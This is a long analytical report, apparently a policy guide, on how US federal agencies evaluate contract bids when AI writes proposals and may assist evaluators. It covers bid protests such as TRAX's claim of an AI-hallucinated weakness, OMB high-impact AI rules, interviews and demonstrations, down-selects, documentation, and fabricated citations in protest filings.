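The dispute over AI is about the one weakness the evaluators assigned to TRAX, which they criticized for planning to realign the existing workforce by mirroring the range's organizational structure. TRAX replied that its proposal mentioned "mirroring" only once, in a different section, and that nothing in the relevant part described such a plan. The Army conceded that it had assigned the weakness in error but argued that the error was harmless.

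GAO agreed and denied the protest on 14 May 2026. The deciding official had listed the weakness but did not rely on it to explain why Southwest Range was better, and continuity of operations mattered significantly less than management and staffing. GAO concluded that the mistake had not harmed TRAX's competitive position. Its public decision doesn't mention AI.

TRAX sued in the Court of Federal Claims in late July. It called the weakness "a classic AI hallucination" that nobody on the evaluation board had checked, according to Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army’s use of AI in contract award could increase transparency*. The Army had said that the deciding official did not use AI to evaluate proposals, but TRAX says the Army "refused to say" whether the board did. TRAX also argues that removing the weakness might have changed the result, given the $29.4 million difference, as Washington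 Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award* reports. The Army declined to comment. No ruling had been found by early December 2026.

The Army concedes the error, but the claim that AI caused it is an allegation. A hallucination could explain the error, but so could a tired evaluator misplacing a phrase, since the proposal did contain the word "mirroring". Either way, an evaluator could have caught it in a few minutes by searching the proposal for that word.

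TRAX's stronger argument may be about Southwest Range's strengths. GAO could treat one unfounded weakness as harmless because the decision relied on those strengths instead, but TRAX says the record doesn't show whether a board member or an AI tool identified them. If a tool also invented some of the strengths, GAO's reasoning about the weakness wouldn't be enough to uphold the award.

GAO, however, compared several of the disputed strengths with the proposals and found them reasonable. For example, TRAX had argued that Southwest Range promised to keep only 97% of the existing staff, when the Army had credited it with 100%. GAO found that the 97% figure described the start of the previous contract, and that the new proposal did promise to keep everyone. TRAX or its lawyers had apparently taken a real number from the wrong context, a mistake that an extraction tool might also make.

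If the strengths are accurate, the court may have to decide whether it matters who first wrote them down. TRAX says courts defer to "agency judgments and discretion, not algorithms". An agency could answer that a finding becomes its own judgment once an official has checked and adopted it, but it would need evidence of the check. In January 2026 the same court blocked another Army order because the Army had not adequately explained its technical evaluation, though that case concerned documentation in general (Perry, 2026, *COFC Reminds Army to Sufficiently Document its Technical Evaluation*).

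In an earlier protest, Salient CRGT challenged its loss of an order for cloud services at the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency. It claimed, among many other things, that the agency had relied on AI instead of its own evaluators. The agency attested that "human evaluators" had assessed the bids, and Salient's next filing didn't respond to this. GAO's *Salient CRGT, Inc* (2026) therefore treated the allegation as abandoned and dismissed it in a footnote on 5 January, while denying the rest of the protest. GAO didn't decide whether the agency had used AI or whether using it would have been improper. Timm says Salient dropped the argument for lack of evidence, which is plausible, but GAO recorded only that Salient hadn't responded.

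### "High-impact" AI

Rules from the White House budget office, OMB, could make such disputes easier to resolve, if they apply. Under a 2025 memo, M-25-21, an AI use is high-impact when its output serves as a "principal basis" for decisions with legal, material, binding or significant effects on rights or safety. This category replaced the Biden administration's separate categories of safety-impacting and rights-impacting AI, according to the law firm HWG.

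Agencies must apply minimum risk management practices to high-impact uses of AI and publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, according to Covington's *OMB issues first Trump 2.0 era requirements for AI use* (2025). *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* adds that they must safely stop using AI that doesn't comply. According to Timm, civilian agencies must also disclose a high-impact use in the solicitation, but OMB's requirements exempt the Defense Department. If Timm is right about the exemption, the requirements would not have helped TRAX or Salient.

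Timm has "no doubt" that evaluating bids with generative AI is high-impact, because the tool may help disqualify a bid, rank it or assign weaknesses to it. Yet Timm counted more than 50 procurement or administrative uses of generative AI, AI agents or language processing in the civilian inventories for 2026, and agencies had labeled only one of those uses high-impact. The few solicitations that warned bidders about AI evaluation all came from the Defense Department.

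The count probably overstates the problem. One of Timm's examples is a GSA tool for outcome-based contracting, but GSA's inventory describes it as an experimental assistant that helps staff write requirements, so it wouldn't evaluate bids. A Health and Human Services tool that assists reviews and helps draft technical evaluation documents is a much better example.

The definition also leaves more room for argument than Timm allows. An agency could argue that a page counter is never the principal basis for an award. That is reasonable for simple checks, but it fails if staff reject a proposal solely because the tool reported a missing section. An agency could also argue that losing a contract doesn't affect a company's rights, since no company has a right to win. This argument is weaker, because bidders have a legal right to a fair evaluation. Agencies would do better to classify each task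 separately, and to treat proposing weaknesses and exclusions as high-impact unless they can show that evaluators reach their findings independently.

Veterans Affairs lists AI tools that check compliance and analyze procurement documents. According to Timm, because the department did not label these tools high-impact, it had no independent review, ongoing monitoring or operator training for them. In June 2026 the department's inspector general criticized it for not labeling its chatbot, VA GPT, high-impact. Leaders had compared the chatbot to a search engine, which the inspector general called a flawed comparison. The inspector general's review concerned clinical use, so it supports Timm's point about procurement only by analogy.

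An agency might catch such cases early by reviewing proposed uses as GSA does. Under GSA's *Artificial intelligence compliance plan*, a member of its AI safety team takes charge of each proposed use and must summarize it in their own words for the rest of the team. Someone explaining what a "document analysis" tool does will probably notice if it drafts descriptions of proposals' weaknesses.

### Evaluators who use AI unofficially

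An inventory can't include a tool that nobody reported. An evaluator with many proposals to read and little time could paste one into a public chatbot and ask it to list the proposal's weaknesses. Lawyers call the use of AI tools without the agency's approval "shadow AI." It could expose a company's prices and technical secrets to an outside provider, and the contract file would contain no record of it.

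Nobody seems to have measured how often evaluators do this, though the Agriculture Department's inspector general warned in May 2026 that poor inventory controls there increased the risk of shadow AI, according to Timm.

Losing companies may have trouble telling whether evaluators used AI. The National Law Review's *Shadow AI in Government Contract Proposal Evaluations* (2026) advises them to look for repetitive wording, generic criticisms such as "lacks sufficient detail", and findings that misstate the proposal. Federal evaluators wrote generic criticisms long before chatbots existed, so such wording proves little, just as AI detectors prove little about whether a bidder used AI. A misstatement is better evidence, but it only shows that someone made an error, not that AI caused it. Burr & Forman suggests that companies ask in their debriefings whether evaluators used AI, although the agency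 may not know.

A ban on AI would be hard to enforce inside an agency for the same reasons it is hard to enforce on bidders. The highway office would probably do better to give evaluators an approved tool, specify which jobs they may use it for, and have each evaluator sign a short statement of what they used. Before approving the tool, the office should ask the provider the same questions about data that a careful bidder would.

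### Whether people have time to check

SOCOM's clause, like most advice on the subject, relies on a person to review the AI's output. At a conference on 21 October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, said keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because government no longer has the resources (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He wanted AI tools to do the work and report back.

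Rojas was talking about AI tools in general, and mainly about security, not bid evaluation. His conditions included minimal privileges for AI agents and continuous monitoring of the networks they run on. Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection spoke in favor of human review at the same event. Still, the staffing problem applies equally to contracting offices, where the safeguards Rojas described wouldn't help much. Limiting what an agent can do on a network can stop it from leaking a proposal, but won't help reviewers detect a weakness the agent has invented in one.

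The highway office can estimate how much review it has time for. Without AI, its three evaluators would need 6,000 hours to evaluate 500 proposals. Suppose a tool lists ten findings per proposal, and one person takes six minutes to check each against the text. This would take an hour per proposal, or 500 hours in all, and would catch most errors like the one in the TRAX evaluation. But it would miss any strength absent from the tool's list, because the person would check only the listed findings.

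To catch omissions too, one evaluator could read each proposal in full and write down findings before seeing the tool's list. At four hours per proposal, that adds 2,000 hours, for a total of 2,500, which is more than a year of full-time work for one person. The office still saves more than half of the original work, but it gives up two of its three independent readers. An office that can't spare 2,500 hours can't honestly promise bidders that its evaluators will review every proposal for themselves, so it should decide whether it has the time before it issues the RFP.

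## Testing ability with interviews, presentations and demonstrations

An office that lacks time to read responses can spend some of its time watching firms work instead. In the 2026 RFI that Wilkinson quoted, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) asked vendors to recommend "specific evaluation methods" for this purpose. The RFI was for Stella, a planned platform where ICE's developers would build and test AI tools.

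Vendors had to answer ICE in writing, so a firm without the ability could have used a chatbot to recommend excellent methods. ICE doesn't appear to have published the answers or said which methods it will use. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *ICE plans AI assistant to have role in use case development* that the agency was still finalizing the platform's architecture and models in September.

In a separate RFI reproduced by G2Xchange, ICE's investigations arm planned to select several respondents for live demonstrations. An agency can therefore test products before it writes an RFP, but it should keep these tests short because firms can't win a contract at that stage.

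A proposal contains promises, such as a price, and information about the firm and its plans. Edwards notes in *The Revolutionary Overhaul of FAR Part 15* that much of what agencies evaluate is the information. A chatbot can write this information at no risk to the firm, but an agency can replace some of it with evidence that is harder to invent. The table gives rough costs for the highway office, valuing firms' time at $90 an hour.

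| Method | Agency's cost per firm | Firm's cost | How AI can still help a weak firm | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified past work | Half an hour of searches and calls | Up to an hour | Invents or borrows projects | Whom staff called, when, and what the customer confirmed |
| Live interview, 30 minutes | 1.5 person-hours with three evaluators | A few hours | Shows answers on a second screen | Questions, answers and their effect on the rating |
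| Oral presentation, two hours | 8 person-hours with four evaluators | About 40 hours of preparation, or $3,600 | Writes the script and predicts questions | Recording, slides or notes |
| Technical demonstration, two hours | 8 person-hours, plus setup | About 40 hours, plus travel | Builds a convincing mock-up | Test steps, results and preferably video |
| Timed task on supplied data | Minutes, after perhaps 80 hours preparing the data | About a day | Does the task with a general-purpose model | Data, answer key, outputs and scoring method |
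| Paid prototype | Perhaps $50,000, plus supervision | Several weeks, mostly paid | Writes most of the software | Contract, test plan and measured results |

### Checking past work and questioning people

Past work is the easiest thing to check. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) Procurement Innovation Lab, which coaches purchasing teams, recommends evaluating experience first, according to the Federal Acquisition Institute's *Procurement Innovation Lab Primer Master Video Transcript*. HSToday, a homeland security news site, reported that some DHS teams have asked for experience as a case study that sets out methods, metrics and outcomes. A chatbot can fill in that format very well, so calling the customer matters more than reading the case study.

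Before an interview, evaluators pick three or four claims that only someone involved in the work could explain. They ask the engineer named in the submission about these claims, follow up on the answers, and record how each answer affected the rating. The highway office might ask how the software distinguished a crack from a water stain on a particular bridge, and what it got wrong there.

A reseller's employee could read a chatbot's answers from a second screen, and the answers to general questions about cracks would probably be good. The office should therefore ask about events that it can check with the customer.

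An oral presentation replaces part of the written technical proposal. Under the codified Federal Acquisition Regulation's *15.102 Oral presentations*, a prerecorded video without live dialogue doesn't count as one. The solicitation may specify who must speak, what they may bring and how long they have. The rewritten Part 15 keeps a section on oral presentations, but an office working from it should check the current wording.

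The DHS lab describes three ways to put the same questions to every firm. Staff can send them days or weeks ahead, hand them over up to an hour before the session, or interrupt the presentation to ask them. Questions sent weeks ahead now test little more than a written proposal does. An hour is also plenty of time to get answers from a chatbot, so the highway office should keep its most important questions for the session.

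Staff can also ask a firm about something it has just said. Contracting officers often avoid this because they fear accidentally starting negotiations, which would require them to negotiate with every firm in the competitive range. The lab considers the risk small. Sapient Government Services, a losing bidder, argued that such questions amounted to negotiations, but GAO disagreed because the exchange took place entirely within a three-hour session and the firm could not submit anything afterward. The highway office should likewise refuse new material once a session ends.

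The agency needs a record of the session but doesn't have to film it. Slides, notes or the evaluators' report may be enough, according to the lab. The government guide *D-5 Oral Presentations* notes that an exact record can help in a protest. Filming costs almost nothing, and if a firm later denies saying something, as TRAX did over "mirroring", staff can check the recording in minutes. The written contract should include any promise from the session that the agency wants to enforce.

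### Watching the product work

Customs and Border Protection used demonstrations when buying density meters, which help officers find contraband hidden in places such as car tires. Each firm brought its product, showed staff how to use it, and left it for a couple of days of further tests. Border Patrol agents took part. The demonstrations exposed problems that few firms would have volunteered in a written proposal. According to the Federal Acquisition Institute, the team learned that some meters were too large for everyone to use with one hand and that others worked badly for left-handed users.

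The highway office could invite a firm to demonstrate its software on photographs the firm has never seen, with a bridge inspector operating it. The photographs should include wet steel and poor light. If the firm chose the photographs, it could use a coding assistant to build a mock-up with prepared results in days.

But a reseller might connect its mock-up to a general-purpose AI model that can find cracks. If the model finds them reliably, the reseller has a working product, and the office shouldn't reject it just because the firm built it last week. The office still wouldn't know whether the firm can support the software for five years, so it also needs to check the firm's past work.

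The office could test many firms at once with a timed demonstration. It would photograph several bridges, have inspectors mark the cracks, and keep the marked copies secret. It would then send all the firms 5,000 unmarked photographs at the same time and give them two hours to return the location of each crack. A person who spent 30 seconds on each photograph would need about 42 hours, so a small firm couldn't easily do the work by hand. Ordinary software could count each firm's missed cracks and false alarms.

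Testing 500 firms this way would cost the office little more than testing 12. The method suits software with measurable results, but it would not help the office choose a firm to advise it on bridge policy. Photographs of bridges may also be too sensitive to send to 500 firms the office doesn't know.

Buyers call a purchase built around a practical test "challenge-based acquisition". Roe, Turnipseed and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping Humans in Command* that operational risk and fit with an agency's mission are hard to capture with automated analysis. Inspectors should still try the best-scoring products themselves rather than rely on the scores alone.

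For a paid prototype, the office might give three firms $50,000 each to analyze the same two bridges for a month, and inspectors would check the results by hand. The total of $150,000 is just under 4% of the $4 million purchase. The office would see how each firm copes with bad weather, missing photographs and questions from staff. Payment also makes the test affordable for a small company. But this works only for a few finalists, and the office has to find the money before it knows whether any of them is good enough.

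### The down-select and its hours

In a down-select, every firm sends a short first submission and only a few go on to a longer second phase. The rewritten Part 15 has a similar approach called "phased acquisition". Panichelli (2026) writes in *Decoding a Revolution* that the solicitation must state what firms need to do to advance.

If the highway office receives 500 two-page submissions, its work might look like this.

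| Step | Assumption | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|
| First reading | 500 submissions, one reader, 15 minutes each | 125 |
| Checking past work | 60 promising firms, half an hour each | 30 |
| Demonstrations | 12 firms, two hours each, four evaluators | 96 |
| Total | | 251 |

Evaluating 500 full proposals would take 6,000 hours, but a short first phase may save less time than that figure suggests. The Commerce Department blames short first phases for quick entries, so a full-length RFP might not have attracted 500 firms.

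The down-select takes 251 hours, enough to evaluate about 21 full proposals at 12 hours each. It more than doubles the office's work if a full-length RFP would have drawn ten proposals (120 hours), but saves almost two-thirds of the work if the RFP would have drawn 60 (720 hours). With three readers for each first submission, the total rises to 501 hours and the break-even point to about 42 full proposals. An office should estimate how many full proposals it would get before it decides to shorten the first submission.

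The two pages also have to include something that helps readers tell capable firms from the rest. Suppose 25 of the 500 firms can do the work. If readers choose 12 by polish, and polish is now unrelated to ability, their choice is effectively random. The chance that at least one capable firm reaches the demonstrations would be about 46%. The office would do better to reuse the project question from its RFI, which gives staff something to check.

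The office must also decide whether to exclude the other 488 firms or only advise them to stop. In an advisory down-select, any firm can ignore the advice and continue. The DHS lab says that of a few hundred firms that received such a notice, only one continued. In that case, the team running the procurement had left just three days between phases, and the firm had already finished its second proposal.

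*Creating an infrastructure for procurement innovation at DHS* (Kelman, 2020), however, describes a purchase called FLASH in which most bidders ignored the advice. The contract was very large, and first-phase submissions didn't count toward the award. DHS later wrote its own rules, under which these submissions do count, so a firm that does badly in the first phase has less reason to continue.

Cheap drafting could again weaken the advice, because a reseller that can write its second proposal for $200 has little to lose by continuing. A working demonstration would cost it more to prepare. Even so, if a tenth of the 488 firms insisted on giving one, the office would have to watch 49 more demonstrations, which would take another 392 person-hours.

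A firm down-select avoids this by excluding everyone who doesn't advance, but excluded companies can generally protest. The risk of a protest is smaller for an order under an existing multiple-award contract. According to the DHS lab, companies can't protest such orders at civilian agencies if the orders are worth less than $10 million. If the highway office used such a contract for its $4 million purchase, it could probably exclude companies with little risk of a protest.

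### Interviewing only suspected AI users

The Department of Commerce's FAIR appendix includes a sample clause that lets the government interview an offeror if it suspects, at its sole discretion, that AI generated or significantly influenced part of a submission. The interview is virtual, lasts up to 30 minutes and takes place before the government finalizes the rating for the relevant factor. The government may interview only "suspect offerors", and its questions may cover everything the firm wrote for that factor.

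Under the rewritten Part 15, as Edwards quotes it, an agency can ask one offeror for clarification without having to ask the others. GAO had already taken this position in a case involving Serco, according to Wifcon, a website on federal contracting. But clarifications can't change a proposal in any important way or correct its deficiencies.

The sample clause seems to go beyond clarification, because the interview serves to assess the firm's qualifications. Suppose two firms submit equally thin accounts of their experience, and the office interviews only the one that used a chatbot. If that firm's engineer answers well and its rating rises, the other firm could reasonably complain that it had no chance to improve its own rating. If the engineer does badly, the interviewed firm could reasonably complain that its competitor avoided a test it might also have failed. No protest decision on the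 clause has come to light, and Sapient's case offers only limited support for it, since GAO treated the questions there as part of a planned oral presentation.

Evaluators would also have trouble deciding which firms to suspect of using AI. They would have to rely on detectors or their own sense of style, and both are unreliable on text that AI has only lightly edited. A firm that wrote a vague proposal by hand might deserve an interview more than one that used a chatbot to correct its grammar.

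Interviewing everyone who reaches the second phase would be fairer than interviewing only suspects and would take little more time. With three evaluators, 12 half-hour interviews take 18 person-hours, only 10.5 more than interviewing five suspects. In the first phase, the office doesn't have time to interview all 500 firms, which would take 750 person-hours, or even just 300 suspects, which would take 450.

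Commerce already has a standard clause that works roughly this way. Its *Instructions for Oral Presentations* states that the government intends to hold presentations with the offerors in the competitive range, and it doesn't mention suspicion. The highway office could adapt the clause for its 12 finalists.

### What agencies have reported

The largest well-documented example is a purchase of about $3 billion by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of DHS, to provide medical staff for Covid vaccination centers. *The DHS Procurement Innovation Lab is still busy* (Kelman, 2022) reports that 54 vendors each sent six pages about their experience. FEMA evaluated these submissions in 15 days and invited six vendors to continue with a two-hour presentation and a 12-page proposal. Five others continued against its advice. FEMA evaluated the second phase in eight days.

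A smaller purchase went even faster. *The LAB's Yearly Digest*, from the Department of Commerce, describes how an office running semiconductor research programs bought scientific and technical support. Nineteen firms sent five-page accounts of their experience. The office advised 13 of them to stop, and all 13 did. Four of the remaining six won agreements. The program office spent less than 16 hours on training, evaluation and write-ups.

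| Purchases | Companies | Days from solicitation to award | Protests |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMA medical staff | 54 entered, 11 continued | 79 | Not reported |
| Commerce semiconductor research support | 19 entered, 6 continued | 41 | None |
| Commerce, 10 purchases in fiscal 2024 | 13.5 on average | 74 on average | Not reported |
| DHS lab, 20 purchases in fiscal 2022 | 8 on average | 138 on average | Not reported |

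The DHS averages come from the lab's yearbook, as reported by HSToday. Nearly all these figures come from organizations that promote the methods. The DHS teams had also asked for the lab's help, so they may have been unusually willing or well run. Nobody made matching purchases the old way for comparison. FEMA was also buying in an emergency, which tends to speed everyone up.

None of these purchases came close to 500 entries. At FEMA's pace, evaluating 500 six-page submissions would have taken about 139 days. Shorter submissions would take less time, but the results are much better evidence for a competition with 20 or 50 firms than for the volume Chaudhry described.

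Some of the older methods would also work less well today. In two DHS technology purchases that took 42 and 57 days, firms first certified their own abilities and then gave a 30-minute interactive presentation, according to HSToday. If 500 firms can enter, a reseller will certify whatever the form requires, so the first phase will hardly reduce the number of presentations.

Faster evaluation doesn't shorten the rest of the process. The Department of Commerce's ten purchases took an average of 39 days from solicitation to finished evaluations, then another 35 days to reach an award. The department attributes much of the second period to reviews and edits.

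The evidence on protests is limited but mildly encouraging. According to the DHS lab, several losing firms protested that questions at presentations amounted to improper negotiations, and GAO rejected the argument every time. In another case, Leidos complained that DHS had misunderstood its presentation. GAO replied that a firm is responsible for answering questions thoroughly, just as it is for writing a clear proposal.

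### Small firms, good performers and full calendars

Live tests can cost a small firm more than writing does. The capable newcomer from the earlier example had a 3% chance at a $200,000 profit, worth $6,000. If it had to spend $5,600 on a full proposal and $3,600 preparing a presentation, it would not bid. In a down-select, it might spend $300 on two pages and prepare the presentation only if the office invited it. As one of 12 equally matched finalists, it would then have a chance worth about $16,700, well above the $3,600 cost of preparing the presentation.

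Travel to an in-person session could add a few thousand dollars. A video call removes that cost but makes it easier for presenters to use a chatbot unseen. The office could offer video to everyone and rely on questions whose answers it can check, or have firms ship the product for inspectors to test without them.

Presentations may also reward the wrong skill. Kelman, who promoted them in the 1990s as head of the White House's procurement policy office, complains that they soon became rehearsed shows by whoever had the best speaking voice, with dazzling slides and no back-and-forth. Chatbots now make it easier to produce the slides and rehearse. An engineer who is nervous, or who speaks English as a second language, could lose to a good salesperson, as such engineers once lost to good proposal writers.

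The highway office can reduce this by banning slides, requiring the people who would do the work to attend, and spending most of the session on questions and the product. It should rate the answers, not the delivery. If the software can run on the office's own photographs, the office should give the results more weight than anything the firm says about them.

Scheduling is the hardest constraint for an office that has lost staff. At two demonstrations a day, 12 finalists would occupy four evaluators for six working days. Firms that go later get more time to prepare and may hear what earlier firms were asked, so the office should draw lots for the order and use a new set of equally difficult photographs each day. If the office can't free four people for six days, it would do better to test six finalists properly than to rush through 12.

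## Fabricated content, rejected bids and legal disputes

The highway office will reject most firms however it picks its finalists, and some of them may protest. It needs a legally valid reason for each rejection, supported by its own file.

### Lawful grounds for setting a proposal aside

An agency can reject a proposal that arrives late, leaves out something the solicitation required, or offers something that doesn't meet its terms. If the agency plans to negotiate, it can also drop proposals with no realistic chance of winning. According to Pub K Group, GAO recently reaffirmed that such proposals don't belong in the competitive range, the group selected for negotiation.

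Rejecting a bid for lateness or missing items takes the least judgment, and software can check for some of these problems. In 2026 the Army ran a competition for up to 350 professional services contracts with a combined ceiling of $50 billion. Its upload portal refused any file whose name didn't follow a set format. The JAAW Group, a small business bidding through a joint venture, tried several file names on the last day. One misspelled the bidder's name, and another still contained the placeholder letters. JAAW protested that the portal and the solicitation gave conflicting instructions. GAO found that they did not conflict and dismissed the protest (*The JAAW Group, LLC*, 2026). According to the Army, more than 1,300 other offerors named their files correctly.

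The check took none of the Army evaluators' reading time, but it didn't test a bidder's ability, and a chatbot can name a file correctly. Such a check also depends on a working portal. In May, JAAW had protested that the portal failed on the last two days before an earlier deadline, and the Army fixed it and gave all bidders another six weeks.

Veterans Affairs excluded a firm from a janitorial competition worth up to $50 million because its proposal lacked a required certification. The firm called the omission a clerical error, but GAO upheld the exclusion because the certification was a material requirement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Janitor Firm Loses Protest of VA Procurement, Ducks AI Sanction* (2026).

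Agencies must use more judgment to find a proposal technically unacceptable, so they should identify the specific deficiency. Law360's *GAO Says Warranty Gaps Reasonably Sank $5M Roofing Bid* reported that GAO found the Air Force had reasonably rejected a $5.1 million roofing bid over its warranty coverage for hail and wind damage. An agency can spend years defending even a sound rejection. The Court of Federal Claims ruled in 2024 that the Army Corps of Engineers had unreasonably disqualified Anders Construction from a diving contract. An appeals court reversed that ruling in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Prevails in Challenge to Order Directing Army Corps Contract* (2026), more than four years after the Corps first agreed to revise the solicitation.

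### Unstated criteria and unequal treatment

Unless the RFP addresses AI use, "it reads like AI" is an unstated criterion, which evaluators are not allowed to apply. GAO does let agencies consider anything reasonably related to a stated factor. If the highway office's RFP lists "understanding of the work" as a factor, evaluators can mark down a page about glare that doesn't explain how the product handles it. But they would be marking it down for the missing explanation, and a page an engineer wrote without AI should get the same rating if it had the same omission.

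Agencies that judge proposals on unstated criteria don't always lose in court. According to Pillsbury, the Court of Federal Claims agreed in a 2025 case about a $128 million award that the Energy Department had used such criteria, but let the award stand because the error hadn't changed the outcome. An office that rejected a firm only because its proposal sounded like a chatbot would struggle to make that argument, since the error would have decided the outcome.

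Evaluators must also treat similar proposals the same way, which chatbots make harder. The Defense Logistics Agency first found Oakland Consulting's bid for a software contract unacceptable and chose Advantaged Solutions. It then discovered that evaluators had treated identical language in the two proposals differently, according to Pillsbury's *Second Bite Denied*. The agency stopped the work, reevaluated both proposals and gave the $130 million order to Oakland. Advantaged Solutions sued, but in January 2026 the court found the correction reasonable.

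If a few chatbots wrote 300 of the highway office's 500 proposals, many paragraphs will be nearly identical. Evaluators reading them weeks apart could easily call a paragraph a strength in one proposal and a weakness in another. The office could use its duplicate-finding software to collect matching passages, then have the evaluators agree on one judgment for each set.

### One rejection that would stand and one that would not

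Suppose the highway office's RFP requires a test report showing that the product has found cracks 0.3 millimeters wide in photographs. The office states in the RFP that it will reject any proposal without a report. It also asks offerors to explain how their product handles wet steel, and doesn't mention AI.

The first firm sends a polished 30-page proposal without the required report. The contracting officer writes that paragraph L.4 requires the report and that two people searched every page and attachment without finding it. This rejection should stand if the office also rejects every other proposal that lacks a report. If the firm thinks the requirement is too strict, it has to protest before the deadline for proposals.

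The second firm includes a report. An evaluator writes "Generic, reads like ChatGPT, no real understanding," adds a score from an AI detector and recommends rejection. This rejection would probably not stand, because the evaluator used a criterion that isn't in the RFP and didn't discuss the report. If another firm earned a "Good" with the same paragraph on wet steel, the office has also treated the two firms unequally.

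The evaluator may still have noticed a real fault. In perhaps ten more minutes, the evaluator could write a better note, explaining that page 12 promises to correct for glare without describing how, although paragraph M.2 asks for an explanation, and that the test report covers only dry concrete. Those faults would justify a lower rating, and perhaps rejection if the RFP makes performance on wet steel a minimum requirement.

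A stated ban on AI would give the office grounds to reject the second firm, but the office would still have to show that the firm broke the ban. A detector score alone is weak evidence of that. No published protest decision seems to have addressed such a rejection.

### What a company can challenge after an RFI

A company usually can't protest at the RFI stage over how an agency handled its response. The law firm Blank Rome explains that GAO hears protests about solicitations and awards and dismisses challenges to earlier notices as premature. But the National Law Review warns that a notice asking for statements of interest or capability may need an immediate protest, so a company should check what the agency will use the notice to decide, not just what the notice is called.

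The Patent and Trademark Office tested the limits of this rule in 2019, when it issued an RFI for software work worth more than $2 billion over ten years and announced that it would invite only the most promising respondents to compete. It received 229 responses three years before ChatGPT was released, so a valuable enough notice could draw hundreds of responses without chatbots. Two officials reviewed the responses without formal criteria and chose 24 firms. They did not choose CGI Federal, which said it had already done nearly $100 million of similar work for the agency.

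CGI and another firm protested, but GAO dismissed both protests in *CGI Federal, Inc.; Ascendant Services, LLC* (2020) because the RFI didn't ask for offers or prices and didn't guarantee anyone a contract. The highway office shouldn't copy this method, because a special statute exempts the patent office from the usual requirement for full and open competition. If the highway office sent its RFP to only 24 of its 500 respondents without such an exemption, the others could protest the restricted competition.

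A company can protest once an agency acts on its research. It can challenge a solicitation that wrongly includes or omits a set-aside, as LJR did against NIH, or an award made without competition. In August 2025 the Court of Federal Claims rejected the IRS's claim that it urgently needed a noncompetitive contract to scan tax filings, according to Pillsbury's *Executive Orders Don't Trump the FAR*. The protester must still show that it could compete for the work, which Hydraulics International could not do.

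RFI answers can become evidence in a bid protest. The Marine Corps asked companies whether they could supply test equipment for radio frequencies up to 6 gigahertz, and seven answered. A protester later alleged that only one company could meet the resulting requirement. GAO disagreed because the agency's research had found at least two, Pub K Group reports. The agency's defense would have been much weaker if the seven answers had been unchecked chatbot drafts.

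Companies also have to file challenges on time. In one phased competition, GAO dismissed a vendor's challenge to the first-phase submission requirement because the vendor filed it after first-phase submissions were due. In the same decision, GAO dismissed the vendor's complaint that the agency had not issued an RFI.

### Eleit Technology v. United States

In *Eleit*, the Army lost mainly because its evaluators had written too little. The Army wanted a contractor to manage technical publications for its Aviation and Missile Command, and five companies sent quotes. The evaluators rated all five "Acceptable" and noted weaknesses in three, but no strengths or weaknesses in the quotes from Eleit and LogiCore. The Army then chose LogiCore because it was cheaper. The award was worth $10.9 million (Setty, 2026, *Judge Sustains Protest Over $10.9M Army Logistics Contract*).

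The solicitation required the Army to choose the quote with the greatest overall benefit and to give technical features more weight than price. But as Perry explains, the evaluators' worksheets mostly repeated the solicitation's definition of "Acceptable". The evaluators used the same sentence to explain why they had found no strengths in each of the five quotes. The official choosing the winner could therefore compare the quotes only on price.

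The worksheets also didn't show whether anyone had applied the Army's rule that any experience a company cited had to be less than five years old. LogiCore had cited much older work.

The Army argued that its streamlined purchasing procedure required little documentation. On 9 January 2026 the court ruled that even this procedure requires enough for a judge to follow the agency's reasoning. It found a substantial chance that Eleit would have won under a proper evaluation and blocked the award. Morrison & Foerster's *Court Rejects Conclusory Evaluation in Federal Supply Schedule Procurement* notes that protests claiming an agency overlooked a bidder's strengths rarely succeed, and that GAO often defers to agencies more than the court does. An agency with little documentation therefore doesn't always lose, but the Army's file contained only five quotes.

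Nobody suggested that the Army used AI. Still, an office with 500 proposals will be tempted to paste the same sentence into 500 worksheets, and a language model can make the repetition harder to see by wording each sentence differently. Pub K Group published a commentary predicting that the first successful protest over AI evaluation will probably result from an agency's failure to document its decisions.

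### What to write down

The amount of writing should depend on the decision. The times below are rough guesses.

| Decision | What the file needs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Setting aside an RFI answer | A short reason, such as "contract number belongs to another firm", and the reader's initials | 1 minute |
| Rejecting a proposal for a missing item | The paragraph that required it, where staff looked, and a second person's confirmation | 5 minutes |
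| Rating a proposal "Acceptable" | What the firm offers that meets each main requirement, with page numbers | 15 minutes |
| Choosing between close proposals | The differences, and why they are or aren't worth the extra cost | 2 hours |

Recording 500 RFI answers at one minute each takes a little over eight hours. Writing notes on 500 proposals at 15 minutes each takes 125 hours, about 2% of the 6,000 hours needed to evaluate them fully. Evaluators should write these notes as they read, because they are unlikely to remember three months later why they rated a proposal "Acceptable".

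The office should also save the version of the RFP that evaluators used and record when the team changed its interpretation of a requirement. If the team decides on the third day that a county's letter counts as a test report, someone has to recheck the proposals it rejected on the first two days.

### Invented citations in protests

Companies have also submitted fabricated material in legal disputes. Burr & Forman's *Gen-AI Misuse in Procurement Litigation* counted cases from 2025 in which a filing showed signs of careless AI use, usually citations to decisions that don't exist. It found no public decision from before 2025 that discussed the problem.

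| Forum, 2025 | Filings | Decisions | Warnings | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | 23 | 12 | 10 | 1 |
| Court of Federal Claims | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Civilian Board of Contract Appeals | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 31 | 20 | 15 | 2 |

These forums and a small-business appeals office handle about 3,600 disputes a year, so the 31 filings are a little under 1% of that number. The true share is probably higher, because most GAO protests end without a published decision.

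GAO sanctioned Oready, a small business that filed 15 protests in eight months. In *Oready, LLC* (2025), GAO found citations to decisions that never existed, citations that combined one company's name with another's case number, and real decisions with invented contents. Oready cited one decision as a win for a company that had objected to letters of intent, but GAO had denied that protest, which was about past performance. Oready blamed typing errors and manual research. GAO had already warned Oready, and this time dismissed the protests. The Armed Services board imposed the other sanction on a law firm's client, striking a brief in which more than 70% of the citations were inaccurate.

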